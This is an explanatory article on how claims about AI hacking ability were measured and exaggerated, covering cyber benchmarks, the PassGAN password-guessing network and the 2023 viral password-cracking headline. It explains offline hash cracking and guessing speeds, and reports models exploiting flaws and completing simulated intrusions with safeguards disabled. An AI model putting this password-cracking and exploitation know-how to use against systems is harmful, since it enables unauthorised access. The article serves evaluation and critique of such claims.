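# Claims about AI hacking ability and how they have been checked, 2017 to 2026

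## What a claim about AI hacking can mean, and how it can be checked

Hacking here means making a computer system do something its owner did not allow. A vulnerability is a software flaw that makes this possible, and an exploit is the input or code that uses the flaw. Since 2017, researchers, companies and newspapers have reported that AI does some part of this work far better than earlier tools. The best-known reports concern PassGAN, a neural network from 2017 that guesses passwords; OpenAI's GPT-4, which reportedly exploited 87% of a set of known vulnerabilities in a 2024 study; and Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026 and gave only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. Some of these reports overstated their evidence, and some of the dismissals that followed were out of date within months.

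A CVE is a numbered entry in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a shared catalogue of publicly known vulnerabilities. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not know about. A one-day is a publicly known flaw for which the owner of the target system has not yet installed the fix. Most of the recent tests concern agents, which are language models connected to tools such as a terminal or a browser. Agents act over many steps instead of answering a single question.

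### Five claims that headlines merge

"AI can hack" may stand for any of these:

1. A model can recognise a flaw when someone shows it the faulty code.
2. A model can discover a flaw, not known before, in a large codebase.
3. A model can write a working exploit for a flaw.
4. A model can carry out a whole attack on a network.
5. Real attackers are using models in this way.

Guessing passwords needs no software flaw and so sits outside the list, though the same checks apply to it.

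Recognition takes the least effort to test. The tester gives the model one function and asks whether it is vulnerable. Often the function alone does not provide enough information to answer. For example, code that uses a memory address without checking it is dangerous only if some other part of the program can pass it a bad address. *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) therefore replaces yes/no scoring with a check of whether the model's explanation matches the documented flaw. It also tests the model on the repaired version of the same function, because a model that gives the same warning for both versions has not located the flaw.

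In a discovery task, the agent isn't told which function contains the flaw. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) describes a test based on 920 historical flaws in open-source projects with a median size of 613,227 lines. In the easier condition, the agent received the crash log and an input that crashed the program, and only had to write a repair. In the harder condition, it received the codebase and had to find a flaw, trigger it and repair it. Claude Opus 4.5, tested on an earlier 615-task version, succeeded on 82.3% of the easier tasks and 19.2% of the harder ones. The newer GPT-5.4, tested on the full set, succeeded on 87.1% and 65.9%. The gap narrowed quickly, but nobody could have predicted a model's score on the harder tasks from its score on the easier ones.

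Discovery also produces false positives, which are reported flaws that are not real. In *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran AI detectors and conventional scanners on 24 active projects or modules, examined 6,442 of the warnings, and found that about 92% were false. That figure combines both kinds of tool, so it doesn't show how accurate the AI detectors were on their own, but it shows that a count of warnings means little until someone has checked them.

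A flaw that crashes a program does not necessarily give an attacker control of it. In *ExploitGym*, Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) gave agents 898 known flaws, each with an input that triggered it, and asked them to run code with privileges they should not have had. With standard defences switched off and a limit of two hours per task, the best agent succeeded on 157. When the researchers repeated those 157 with the defences on, it succeeded on 45. Wang, Schiller and colleagues estimate that only 60–70% of the flaws permit this kind of exploit at all, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Counting only those flaws would raise the agent's score with defences off from 17% to roughly 27%.

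*CyberBinGym* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) scored both abilities by giving agents a compiled program before and after a security fix, without source code. The strongest agent recovered the flaw in 88% of tasks and exploited it in 20%. The order was reversed in *BountyBench* (2025), which drew its tasks from rewards that companies had paid for reported flaws. Agents there did well at exploiting and patching known flaws but struggled to detect new ones. Which ability is harder depends on the software and on what the tester supplies, so a score for one ability can't be used as a lower bound for another.

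A stronger claim is that an AI can carry out a whole attack. Many tests use capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks, which are security puzzles solved by retrieving a hidden string. Britain's AI Security Institute, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, observed that even expert-level puzzles "only test specific skills in isolation", while a real intrusion involves dozens of steps across many machines. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, use a standard seven-stage model of an attack, from scouting the target to acting on the final objective. They criticize testers for concentrating on exploitation and neglecting scouting, evading detection and maintaining access.

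Evaluators test the whole chain of an attack in cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practising attacks. The AI Security Institute's range "The Last Ones" has 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. Its early ranges had no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms. A harder range, Zero Energy, has stronger controls and no deliberately planted way in. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models, with their safeguards disabled, beat the range in every completed run. This is strong evidence that the models can carry out whole attacks in simulation, but it doesn't show how they would fare against a security team that is watching and responding.

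A claim that real attackers use AI can be true when the other four kinds of claim are false. A criminal who has a chatbot polish a deceptive email is using AI in an attack, even though no one has discovered or exploited a software flaw. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, cites a count by the security company CrowdStrike in which attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" rose 89% from 2024 to 2025. Most of those attacks relied on existing methods. Conversely, attackers may not use a capable model, because the laboratory may hold it back or they may have easier routes, such as logging in with stolen passwords.

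### One attempt or many

A model can get very different scores on any of these abilities depending on how many tries it gets. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Its common form comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), which introduced Codex, an OpenAI model that writes programs.

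Suppose a model has the same chance p of success on every attempt at a task, and the attempts are independent, meaning that the outcome of one has no bearing on the next. The chance of failing once is 1 − p. The chance of failing k times in a row is (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 20% chance of success on each attempt, giving it five attempts raises its chance of succeeding at least once to 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%, even though the model is no better.

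The formula holds for a single task but can mislead when applied to an average over many. Codex solved 28.8% of its test problems with one attempt each. From that average, the formula predicts that it would solve 82% with five attempts each and nearly all of them with a hundred. It actually solved 70.2% with a hundred, because some problems were nearly hopeless for the model and repetition does little for those. Attempts at the same task may also not be independent. Shi and colleagues found that agents that failed a task overwhelmingly failed it again on a second try without guidance, because they tended to repeat their mistakes. Instead of using the formula, Chen and colleagues run more attempts than they need (200 per problem) and calculate how often a random batch of k attempts would contain a success.

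The best-of-many figure, pass@k, is useful when someone can tell which attempt succeeded. Someone writing an exploit usually can, because the exploit either works or does not, and can retry easily unless the failures alert a defender. A volunteer who maintains a software library and receives five AI-written bug reports has to check all five, so the single-attempt figure matters more. Published scores mix the two conventions. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models for hacking ability, reports an average success rate of 59% on one set of tasks and "20 of 22 challenges at least once" on another. Epoch AI, which compiled some fifteen benchmarks, found scores based on one, eight, twelve and sixteen attempts.

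### Four checks

A baseline is the result that existing tools or people get on the same task with the same resources. Equal resources are the condition most often missing. Shi and colleagues allowed every agent $10 and 90 minutes per task, and under those limits Claude Opus 4.5 scored 19.2% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 22.6%. More than half of Claude's runs had hit the spending limit. Claude reached 34.1% without that limit, but Gemini was not retested without it, so there is no comparable Gemini result. Counts of discovered flaws have the same problem, because a sudden rise may reflect a better model or much more money spent on looking.

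Unequal set-ups can also make a model look weaker than it is. Evaluators use the term "elicitation" for preparing a model for a test, which includes setting its tools, instructions, number of attempts and budget. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5.5 produced 120 working exploits with OpenAI's safety filters off, and none with the filters on and ordinary instructions. Both results are correct, but the first measures what the model can do and the second measures what a customer could get from it.

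Replication means that other people try to obtain the reported result again. They need the same model, instructions and tasks, which can be hard to match. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) reviewed all 72 papers on language models and security that leading conferences published in 2023 and 2024. Every paper had at least one of nine methodological pitfalls, and the papers discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls present. One pitfall is naming a model too loosely, since a single product name can cover several versions that behave differently. If a replication then fails, the claim may have been wrong, or the model behind the name may have changed. A replication can also appear to succeed by testing an easier task. For example, a second model that is given the faulty function may recognize the flaw without being able to find it in the full code.

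A test built on old flaws may partly measure what a model remembers, because models learn from public text that includes vulnerability reports and fixes. *PatchBench* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol passed 97.3% of the repair tasks in an older benchmark of public flaws, and warns that the model may have reproduced fixes it had memorised. The benchmark is also saturated, meaning that the best models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer distinguish between them.

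One way to check whether a model is recalling known flaws is to compare its results on flaws that became public before and after its training data ends. For Opus 4.5 under the $10 limit, Shi and colleagues found rates of 19.4% before and 18.8% after, which gives no sign of recall. For GPT-5.2 they found 21.7% and 13.0%. They could not distinguish that drop from chance, but recall remains possible. Another way to guard against recall is to keep the tasks private, as Rodriguez and colleagues did with 50 unpublished challenges, but outsiders then cannot repeat the test.

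Only field data, collected by people who investigate attacks, is direct evidence of what attackers do. Rodriguez and colleagues drew on more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks that Google's threat analysts had catalogued. Such records include only what investigators noticed and chose to label as AI-related, and firms that sell protection do much of the counting. The records also go out of date quickly. After the Mythos announcement, CSIS called autonomous AI attacks "largely aspirational", but this described the cases known by then and could not rule out such attacks six months later.

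### From paper to headline

A claim usually begins as a table of results obtained under specific conditions, such as the model used, the number of attempts, the defences turned off and the information supplied. The paper's summary gives the best result. A press release or company launch post keeps the number but replaces the technical verb with a familiar one, so "triggered a crash" may become "hacked". The headline has room for only the number and the verb, so it leaves out the conditions. This can mislead readers without anyone saying anything false. For example, combining the 88% from *CyberBinGym* with the word "exploits" from its title would overstate the exploitation result more than fourfold.

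The conditions most likely to be left out of a claim are those that take a clause to explain: what the tester gave the model at the start, whether safeguards and defences were on, how many runs there were and which of them the figure describes, and what older tools would have scored. The coverage of Zero Energy shows several being left out at once. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, mentions in the summary line but not the headline that safeguards were off. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that five hours was the quickest of 12 runs, and that a setup error had given the model a head start.

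Claims that dismiss AI hacking ability are also repeated without their test conditions. The best agent in *ExploitGym* failed on more than four in five flaws, and a sceptic could quote that accurately without mentioning the two-hour limit. When Wang and colleagues extended the limit to six hours, the agent kept adding successes without reaching a clear plateau, so the shorter limit caused some of the failures.

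## 2017 to 2026: a neural network that guesses passwords

PassGAN learns from leaked passwords and generates its own guesses. Hitaj, Gasti and colleagues proposed it in *PassGAN* (2017) as a replacement for the hand-written rules in password-cracking programs. One headline that year called artificial intelligence the "Slayer of Passwords", and in 2023 the company Home Security Heroes used the tool for its claim that AI cracks half of passwords in under a minute. Most of the counts in the original paper have held up, but its comparison with older tools has not, because the researchers allowed PassGAN many more guesses than the other tools.

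### How offline guessing works

A well-run website stores a hash of each user's password instead of the password itself. A hash is a fixed-length string that a mathematical function computes from the password. The function is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. When someone logs in, the site hashes what they typed and compares the result with the stored hash. A thief who copies the file of hashes can guess passwords on another computer by hashing likely ones and checking whether each result is in the file. This is called offline guessing, and it involves no login page that could block the account after a few wrong tries.

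The number of guesses the thief can make depends on the hash function. *Adversarial Password Cracking*, a 2019 student project at MIT by Nepal, Kontomah and colleagues, uses a common password-strength meter's assumptions of 10 billion guesses per second against a fast function and 10,000 against a deliberately slow one. Many sites also add a different random string, called a salt, to each user's password before hashing it, so the thief has to test every guess separately for each user.

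Trying every possible string works only for short passwords. A standard keyboard has 95 printable characters, so there are 95^10, or about 6 × 10^19, strings of ten characters. Trying them all at 10 billion guesses per second would take about 190 years. Guessing programs therefore concentrate on passwords people tend to choose.

The two best-known password-guessing programs are HashCat and John the Ripper. Their users usually start with a list of dictionary words or previously leaked passwords and apply rules that imitate people's habits. One rule might turn "password" into "Passw0rd!" by capitalising the first letter, replacing "o" with "0" and adding an exclamation mark. A rule set is a file of many such rules. Best64, one of HashCat's standard rule sets, is the most important baseline in the PassGAN paper.

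Statistical models learn the habits from data instead. A Markov model records how often each character follows the ones just before it. If it looks back two characters, the probability of a password is the product, over all its characters, of

P(this character | the two characters before it)

A probabilistic context-free grammar (PCFG) works with larger pieces. It treats "monkey12" as six letters followed by two digits, and multiplies the probability of that pattern by the probabilities of "monkey" among six-letter strings and "12" among two-digit strings. FLA ("Fast, Lean, and Accurate") is a neural network that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University published in 2016, a year before PassGAN. It predicts each character from the characters already generated. All of these models assign a probability to a password, so a program can list each guess once, from most to least likely.

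### How PassGAN produces guesses

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two neural networks trained against each other. In PassGAN, the generator turns 128 random numbers into a string of up to ten characters. The discriminator receives a mixture of real leaked passwords and the generator's strings, and learns to tell them apart. The training program then adjusts the generator so that the discriminator classifies more of the generated strings as real. Hitaj and colleagues ran 199,000 rounds of this training. Afterwards they needed only the generator, which produced one guess from each new set of random numbers.

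Such a system needs no hand-written rules or description of what a password looks like. But the generator gives no probabilities, so a program can't use it to list the thousand likeliest passwords. The program can only keep drawing samples, and common passwords come up repeatedly. When Hitaj and colleagues drew 50 billion samples, they got about 7 billion different passwords, and the other 86% of the samples were repeats.

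### The test and its first misreadings

The main data came from RockYou, a games company whose password file leaked in 2009. The company had stored the passwords without hashing them, so the leak contains passwords that are hard to guess as well as easy ones. Hitaj and colleagues kept the 29.6 million entries of ten characters or fewer, trained every tool on 80% of them and set aside 20% for testing. In a revised version of the paper, they also removed every test password that occurred in the training data, which left 1,978,367 different passwords to test on.

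The researchers ran a second test on 40,593,536 passwords from LinkedIn, again excluding any that were in the training data. LinkedIn had stored the passwords as hashes, so this collection includes only those that someone had already cracked, often with HashCat or John the Ripper. The researchers note that this may favour the rule-based tools.

With 7 billion different guesses, PassGAN matched 676,439 of the RockYou passwords, or 34.2%, and 8,878,284 of the LinkedIn passwords, or 21.9%. The paper's introduction wrongly gives 34.6% for RockYou and 34.2% for LinkedIn, although the counts beside them and the later text give the lower figures. Hitaj, Gasti and colleagues still give 34.2% for LinkedIn in the 2019 conference version, which overstates the result by more than half.

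The first version had reported a higher figure for RockYou, 46.86%. That count included passwords that the tools had seen in training, and it counted repeated passwords more than once. The figure was the share of test passwords that PassGAN had matched, but Dark Reading's *PassGAN*, a 2017 news report, rounded it to 47% and described it as a share of the passwords that PassGAN generated. In the revised test, about one in 10,000 of PassGAN's guesses matched a test password.

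The share of guesses that match also depends on the number of guesses, because common passwords come early. In the MIT project, Nepal and colleagues trained a smaller version and drew 5 million samples, of which 274,965 (5.5%) appeared in their test set. These matches included only 63,110 different passwords. The students had planned to compare their results with HashCat but reported no HashCat figures.

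### Fourteen times as many guesses

For the main comparison, Hitaj and colleagues counted how many RockYou test passwords each existing tool matched. They then ran PassGAN until it matched at least as many. The guess counts below exclude repeated guesses.

| Tool | Guesses by the tool | Passwords matched | Guesses PassGAN needed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John the Ripper, SpiderLab rules | 1 billion | 461,395 | 1.4 billion | 1.4 |
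| PCFG | 1 billion | 486,416 | 2.1 billion | 2.1 |
| Markov model | 0.49 billion | 532,961 | 2.47 billion | 5 |
| HashCat, gen2 rules | 1 billion | 597,899 | 4.8 billion | 4.8 |
| HashCat, Best64 rules | 0.36 billion | 630,068 | 5.06 billion | 14 |
| FLA | 0.75 billion | 652,585 | 6 billion | 8 |

Hitaj and colleagues write that PassGAN needed a number of guesses "within one order of magnitude" of each of the other tools. This is false for Best64, the best of the rule sets, because PassGAN needed 14 times as many different guesses. That ratio favours PassGAN because it ignores repeats. The paper reports that 30 billion samples contained 4.88 billion different passwords, so PassGAN must have produced more than 30 billion strings to reach 5.06 billion different ones. HashCat produced 754 million strings with Best64, including repeats and strings that were too long, so the ratio is about 40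 when all strings are counted.

The paper's figures also allow a fair comparison, at nearly equal numbers of guesses. After a billion samples, PassGAN had made 356 million different guesses, against Best64's 362 million. PassGAN had matched 298,608 test passwords, or 15.1%, less than half of Best64's 31.8%. Hitaj and colleagues acknowledge this only in general terms, saying that rules did as well as other methods or better when the number of guesses was small.

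Some of the smaller ratios in the table are also too favorable to PassGAN. For gen2 and SpiderLab, the researchers drew a billion guesses at random from a longer output, whereas an attacker would try to put the most likely ones first. They stopped FLA at a probability threshold they had chosen, and a lower one would have given it more guesses and probably more matches.

### What PassGAN adds to HashCat

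Attackers usually combine tools, so a weak tool can be useful if it finds passwords that the others miss. To test this, Hitaj and colleagues removed the passwords that Best64 had matched from the two test sets and compared PassGAN's 7 billion guesses with the rest. PassGAN matched another 320,365 passwords from RockYou and 5,262,427 from LinkedIn. The researchers describe this as "51%-73% more passwords than with HashCat alone".

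The arithmetic is right. For RockYou, 320,365 is 51% of HashCat's 630,068 matches, and the same calculation for LinkedIn gives 73%. But in one passage the researchers describe the 51% as a share of the passwords HashCat missed. HashCat missed 1,348,300 passwords, so that share was 24%.

The test had no control for the number of guesses. The combined attack used about 20 times as many guesses as HashCat alone, and any sensible method would match some additional passwords with 7 billion extra guesses. To credit the gain to PassGAN, the researchers would have needed to give FLA, PCFG or a larger rule set the same number of extra guesses and count how many of the remaining passwords each one found.

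In *PassGAN and Hashcat*, a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, Treffers (2025) partly repeated the experiment with a newer build of PassGAN. HashCat with Best64 matched 1,362,155 passwords, and 2 billion guesses from PassGAN added 318,527, a gain of 23%. Treffers had fewer guesses and less training data than the original team, so the smaller gain doesn't refute the original 51%. It does show how much the percentage gain depends on the number of extra guesses.

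In another experiment, Treffers matched about 6.5 million of the LinkedIn passwords with PassGAN, then tried five public rule sets on the remainder. Best64 added 5.3 million matches, and the best of the others added 19.4 million. This suggests that a HashCat user would have gained much more by switching rule sets than by adding PassGAN. The figures are rough. For one of the larger rule sets, Treffers reports 19.1 million matches on the passwords PassGAN had missed, but only 16 million on the full LinkedIn collection with the same word list, and both can't be right. Even 16 million is well above the 11.8 million that PassGAN and Best64 matched together. Treffers also did not give each method the same number of guesses, so this is still not a proper control.

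### The case for counting matches instead of guesses

Hitaj and colleagues accept that PassGAN needs more guesses, but call this drawback "negligible" beside the benefits. A rule set and a word list give a finite number of guesses, while PassGAN can keep producing new ones. An attacker can generate billions of guesses in advance, remove the repeats and store the rest. PassGAN also doesn't require anyone to study leaked passwords by hand to write rules. In an article on the technology news site DIGIT, the co-author Giuseppe Ateniese compared PassGAN to AlphaGo, the program that beat a human champion at Go with strategies new to experts. Ateniese was "certain" that later versions could surpass HashCat, and expected larger networks and more leaked passwords to improve the results.

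Whether the extra guesses take negligible time depends on the hash function. At 10 billion guesses per second, PassGAN's 5.06 billion guesses take half a second. At 10,000 per second, testing one salted hash takes 10 hours with Best64's guesses and almost six days with PassGAN's, though both sets produce the same number of matches. Storing guesses in advance doesn't help much here, because the attacker still has to hash every one.

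Total matches can't rank the tools without a limit on guesses, because exhaustive search would eventually match every password in both test sets. The argument that rules run out of guesses is better, but it applies only to a single rule set with a single word list. FLA and PCFG can also keep guessing far beyond the point where the researchers stopped them.

Some evidence suggests that PassGAN learned patterns that FLA had missed. It produced "pookypooky" after about 100 million attempts, whereas FLA assigned this password such a low probability that it would have needed about 10^29. Hitaj and colleagues argue that a model which predicts each character from the last few has trouble learning that people repeat whole words. This is a weakness in FLA, but HashCat already had a rule that doubles a word.

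### The first critics

Matt Weir, who had helped develop the PCFG method, responded to the first version within weeks. In a message to the John the Ripper mailing list on 26 September 2017, Weir (2017) called PassGAN's results "very poor" and objected to the baselines. The researchers had run John the Ripper with the SpiderLab rules instead of its default rules, and they had combined PassGAN with Best64 without testing any other method in the same combination. Weir judged from the two papers that the Carnegie Mellon network was "much, much more effective" than PassGAN, but he could not test this because PassGAN's code was not public.

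Tim Yardley (2017) agreed in a reply the same day, calling even the Carnegie Mellon work "just so-so". Yardley preferred a private system that built a profile of each user from web searches and used it to guess that user's passwords. PassGAN and FLA have a different task, which is to match as many passwords as possible in a large collection without knowing anything about their owners. Yardley gave no figures to check.

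Hitaj and colleagues answered some of these objections in the revised paper. They removed the training passwords from the test sets and added comparisons with a Markov model, PCFG and FLA. They did not add a control for the HashCat combination. Their estimate of the gain from combining the tools rose from 18–24% in the first version to 51–73% in the revision, but the test sets had changed, so the increase does not mean that PassGAN had improved.

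In 2020, the security tester Aaron Jones ran a test on real hashes for Coalfire's *Baselining PassGAN*. He collected 207,683 hashes from sources with a wide range of password policies, including hashes that nobody had cracked, which avoids the bias in the LinkedIn collection. He compared six word lists with four guessing tools, and trained each tool on the lists it could handle. HashCat applied the same rule set to the output in every case.

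PassGAN was "a bit of a letdown". A training run took 10 to 12 hours, and the generator was too slow to keep even one graphics card busy. A plain word list with rules found far more passwords in 20 minutes. PCFG was the best of the four tools. Jones also trained a version of PassGAN on the passwords that the trial had already cracked and expected it to beat everything, but it came last.

Jones had to assemble a version of PassGAN from other people's code and admitted to having a lot to learn about machine learning, so that build may have caused some of the failure, particularly the slow generation. Jones suggested that such tools could do better as a second step, after training on passwords from one organisation.

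### An equal number of guesses

In *MAYA*, Corrias, De Gaspari and colleagues (2025) finally compared the tools using the same training data and number of guesses. They rebuilt six neural password guessers, including PassGAN and FLA, and took 500 million guesses from each. They did this for each of eight leaked password collections, using passwords of up to 12 characters. On RockYou, PassGAN matched 12.36% of the test passwords and FLA matched 60.47%. Across all eight collections, PassGAN averaged 8.85%, FLA 49.21% and PassFlow, another of the six, 12.76%. Three of the four researchers had earlier developed PassFlow, so they had no obvious reason to favour FLA.

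PassGAN's 12.36% is close to what Hitaj and colleagues, who developed it, had reported: 6.7% after 100 million samples and 15.1% after a billion. The test sets differ, but the agreement suggests that they measured PassGAN correctly and made their mistake in the comparison.

FLA did much better in this benchmark than in the PassGAN paper, where it had matched 33% of the test passwords with 750 million guesses. This is probably partly because Corrias and colleagues kept popular passwords in the test and deleted them from the training data, whereas Hitaj and colleagues had deleted them from the test instead, which left mostly rare passwords to guess. Corrias and colleagues also trained a larger FLA network, so Hitaj and colleagues may have compared PassGAN with a weak version of its strongest competitor.

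PassGAN's repeated guesses do not explain the gap between it and FLA. Repeats counted toward the budget of 500 million, and only about 55% of PassGAN's guesses were distinct. But when Corrias and colleagues doubled its output from 250 million to 500 million guesses, its matches rose by only about a fifth, and it would have needed almost five times as many matches to equal FLA.

Contrary to Ateniese's forecast, PassGAN did not keep improving with more leaked passwords. It matched 9.6% of the RockYou test set after training on one million passwords, 12.8% after three million and 12.4% after ten million. On LinkedIn, it did slightly worse with 40 million training passwords than with one million.

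The benchmark also bears on the claim, in the first version of the PassGAN paper, that PassGAN finds passwords "out of reach for current tools". Corrias and colleagues found that FLA generally matched the passwords that the other models matched, and many more. On two of the collections, all six models together matched only about one percentage point more than FLA alone. PassGAN may well find passwords that Best64 misses, but FLA had probably found most of them already.

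AI can still be useful for guessing passwords. FLA, which Weir had recommended in 2017, is also a neural network, and on average it beat HashCat, John the Ripper, PCFG and a Markov model in this benchmark. PassGPT, a 2023 model with the design of OpenAI's language model GPT-2, generally beat them too. Two of PassGAN's developers, Hitaj and Fernando Perez-Cruz, had worked on PassGPT. It matched 37.21% of passwords on average. On passwords of 11 or 12 characters, PassGPT matched 12.6%, FLA 11.6% and PassGAN 0.07%.

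The lead over rule-based tools is less certain than the lead over PassGAN. HashCat beat every neural model except FLA on the two smallest collections but fell behind on the larger ones. Corrias and colleagues attribute this to how they selected its guesses. They took the first 500 million. HashCat applied every rule to one word before moving to the next, so with a long word list it never reached most of the words. For John the Ripper, they took a random sample from the full output. A professional who knew the limit in advance could have used fewer rules on more words. PCFG, which dates from 2009 and uses no neural network, came within a few percentage points of FLA on the two hardest collections.

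### PassGPT+ in 2026

Earlier neural guessers had learned from passwords alone. In *PassGPT+*, Anand, Lakshmanan and Yari (2026) took GPT-2, which had already learned from web text, and trained it on RockYou, reasoning that people build passwords out of ordinary language. With 100 million guesses, PassGPT+ matched 22.53% of the test passwords, and the researchers list 19.37% for PassGPT and 6.73% for PassGAN. It also matched 17.72% of a sample from a 2020 leak, from which they had removed every password in RockYou.

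HashCat was slightly ahead of PassGPT+ at 10,000 and 100,000 guesses. PassGPT+ led at a million, and at 10 million it had 5.66% against HashCat's 4.65%. Anand and colleagues give no HashCat figure for 100 million guesses, the number used for their main result.

This comparison also uses unequal guess counts, this time to PassGAN's disadvantage. The PassGAN percentages come from Hitaj and colleagues, whose 100 million samples contained only 53 million different passwords. Anand and colleagues counted 100 million different passwords for PassGPT+ and used a different test set. PassGPT+ still ranks above PassGAN, which reached only 15.1% even with 356 million different guesses. Its three-point lead over PassGPT is more doubtful because it rests on a single run. PassGPT+ is also a larger network with more rounds of training, so the web text may not have caused the gain.

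The comparison omits FLA. Corrias and colleagues had found that FLA matched 24% more passwords than PassGPT on RockYou, and PassGPT+ leads PassGPT by 16%. The guessing budgets and test sets differ too much to combine the two figures, so it is unclear whether PassGPT+, from 2026, is better than FLA, a neural network from 2016.

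## 2023: the headline that AI cracks half of passwords in under a minute

PassGAN was more than five years old when it made mainstream news. Home Security Heroes published *AN AI JUST CRACKED YOUR PASSWORD* on 7 April 2023. The company said it had run PassGAN on a list of 15.68 million common passwords and cracked 51% of them in under a minute, 65% in under an hour, 71% in under a day and 81% in under a month. The passwords came from the 2009 RockYou leak, which Hitaj and colleagues had also used in 2017. A table gave cracking times for passwords of up to 18 characters, including under six minutes for any seven-character password.

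Many news sites called Home Security Heroes a cybersecurity firm. It reviews identity-protection services and earns a commission when readers buy them through its links, as the company explains in *How We Actually Test & Score Every Identity Theft Protection Service*. That was a reason to ask how the company obtained its figures, though it doesn't make them wrong.

### The words that reporters added

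The company had claimed that PassGAN could crack 51% of common passwords in a minute and 81% in a month. Android Authority's *New study shows how scary fast today's AI is at cracking passwords* (2023) opened with the chatbots Bing Chat and Bard, then described PassGAN as a "new" tool, though it was not new. 9to5Mac's *Terrifying study shows how fast AI can crack your passwords* credited "the latest AI", which PassGAN was not, with compromising "51% of passwords", leaving out the word "common". TechRadar's *AI can crack most passwords in less than a minute* went further, claiming that AI could crack "almost all passwords easily".

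Some outlets also got the numbers wrong. ZDNET's *How an AI tool could crack your passwords in seconds* gave five years as the time to crack a nine-character password with every type of character, while gHacks' *PassGAN AI can crack your passwords in seconds* gave two weeks. Kerai (2023) wrote in *AI Can Crack Eight-Character Passwords in Under Seven Hours* that the tool "instantly cracked 81% of commonly used passwords in less than a month". The company, which now calls itself Security Hero, later claimed coverage in more than 500 outlets.

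The company left out the information reporters needed to check the claim. It did not name the hash function or the hardware, and it gave no results for other tools on the same passwords. It was also unclear whether PassGAN had been trained on the passwords it was tested on. TechRadar took the 15.6 million passwords to be training data, while other outlets described them as the test set. If they were both, the percentages partly measure how well PassGAN reproduced its training data.

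### Seven characters in six minutes

The claim about seven-character passwords is the easiest to check. With 95 printable characters, there are 95^7, or about 7 × 10^13, possible passwords of that length. Trying them all in six minutes, or 360 seconds, requires

7 × 10^13 ÷ 360 ≈ 1.9 × 10^11 guesses per second,

which is about 190 billion. A benchmark from Hashcat (2023), posted on the program's forum ten weeks before the report, shows what ordinary hardware could do at the time. One RTX 4090, a graphics card for playing video games, made 155.9 billion guesses per second against MD5, an old and fast hash function. Against NTLM, a fast hash that Windows uses, it made 285.8 billion. The card could therefore try every seven-character password in about seven and a half minutes with MD5 and four minutes with NTLM, using no AI at all.

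PassGAN is poorly suited to this kind of search. To be sure of cracking any seven-character password, it would have to generate all 7 × 10^13 of them. Hitaj and colleagues drew 7 billion different guesses from it, one ten-thousandth of that number. Their version also generated passwords of at most ten characters, while the company's table went up to 18.

The table's times look like the number of possible passwords divided by a fixed guessing speed, and are probably not measurements of PassGAN. The figure for 15 mixed characters is 14 billion years, which nobody can have timed. Five of the times that news sites reprinted can be used to test this explanation, because it is clear which characters they cover.

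| Password | Reported time | Possible passwords | Implied guesses per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 upper- and lowercase letters | 22 seconds | 1.0 × 10^12 | 47 billion |
| 13 digits | 3 minutes | 1.0 × 10^13 | 56 billion |
| 11 lowercase letters | 23 hours | 3.7 × 10^15 | 44 billion |
| 18 digits | 10 months | 1.0 × 10^18 | 38 billion |
| 11 upper- and lowercase letters and digits | 38 years | 5.2 × 10^19 | 43 billion |

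The number of possible passwords grows about 50-million-fold from the first row to the last, but the implied speed stays between 38 and 56 billion guesses per second, and most of that spread comes from rounding. Hive Systems, a security company, publishes a similar table every year. Its *Are Your Passwords in the Green in 2023?* (2023) reports that the RTX 2080, a graphics card from 2018, makes about 37 billion MD5 guesses per second, and that many online strength checkers still assume 40 billion. The supposed AI times therefore match the time a five-year-old graphics card would take to try every possible password.

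The six-minute figure also fits that speed if the company counted about 14 symbols instead of the 33 on a keyboard (including the space). That gives 76^7 possible passwords, and trying them all in six minutes would require about 41 billion guesses per second. The table's longest time, six quintillion years for 18 mixed characters, does not fit. The same calculation gives about six quadrillion years, so someone may have confused the two words.

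Conventional tools on newer hardware could beat the company's time of seven hours for a password of eight mixed characters. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's flagship gaming GPU can crack complex passwords in under an hour* reports Hive's times for the same length as four hours on the 2018 card and 59 minutes on the RTX 4090. Hive allowed only eight different symbols, which shortens the search. With the 76 possible characters the company's table seems to assume, the RTX 4090 would need about two hours.

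All these times are for fast hashes, so the six-minute figure depends mainly on how a website stored its passwords. With bcrypt, a deliberately slow function, the RTX 4090 made only 239,600 guesses per second, so trying every seven-character password would take about nine years. Bcrypt salts each password, so an attacker would have to repeat that work for each user. The benchmark used a low setting of 32 rounds of hashing. Hive Systems' *Are Your Passwords in the Green?* (2026) found that common software uses at least 1,024 rounds by default. At 1,024 rounds, the nine years would become roughly 300.

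### What a word list would have done

A slow hash gives much less protection to a common password, because an attacker doesn't need to try every string. Ars Technica, a technology news site, asked Jeremi Gosney, an expert on password cracking, about the company's claims. Gosney said the RockYou word list alone would crack these passwords at once. The company had taken its test passwords from the same leak as the list, so hashing every entry in the list would match all of them, not just 51%.

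At the RTX 4090's speeds, hashing 15.68 million passwords takes about a ten-thousandth of a second with MD5. With bcrypt at the benchmark's setting, it takes 65 seconds for each user's password. This shows that the test was too easy to be evidence of PassGAN's ability. It does not prove that the word list would work well against a new leak, since the list already contains the passwords used in this test.

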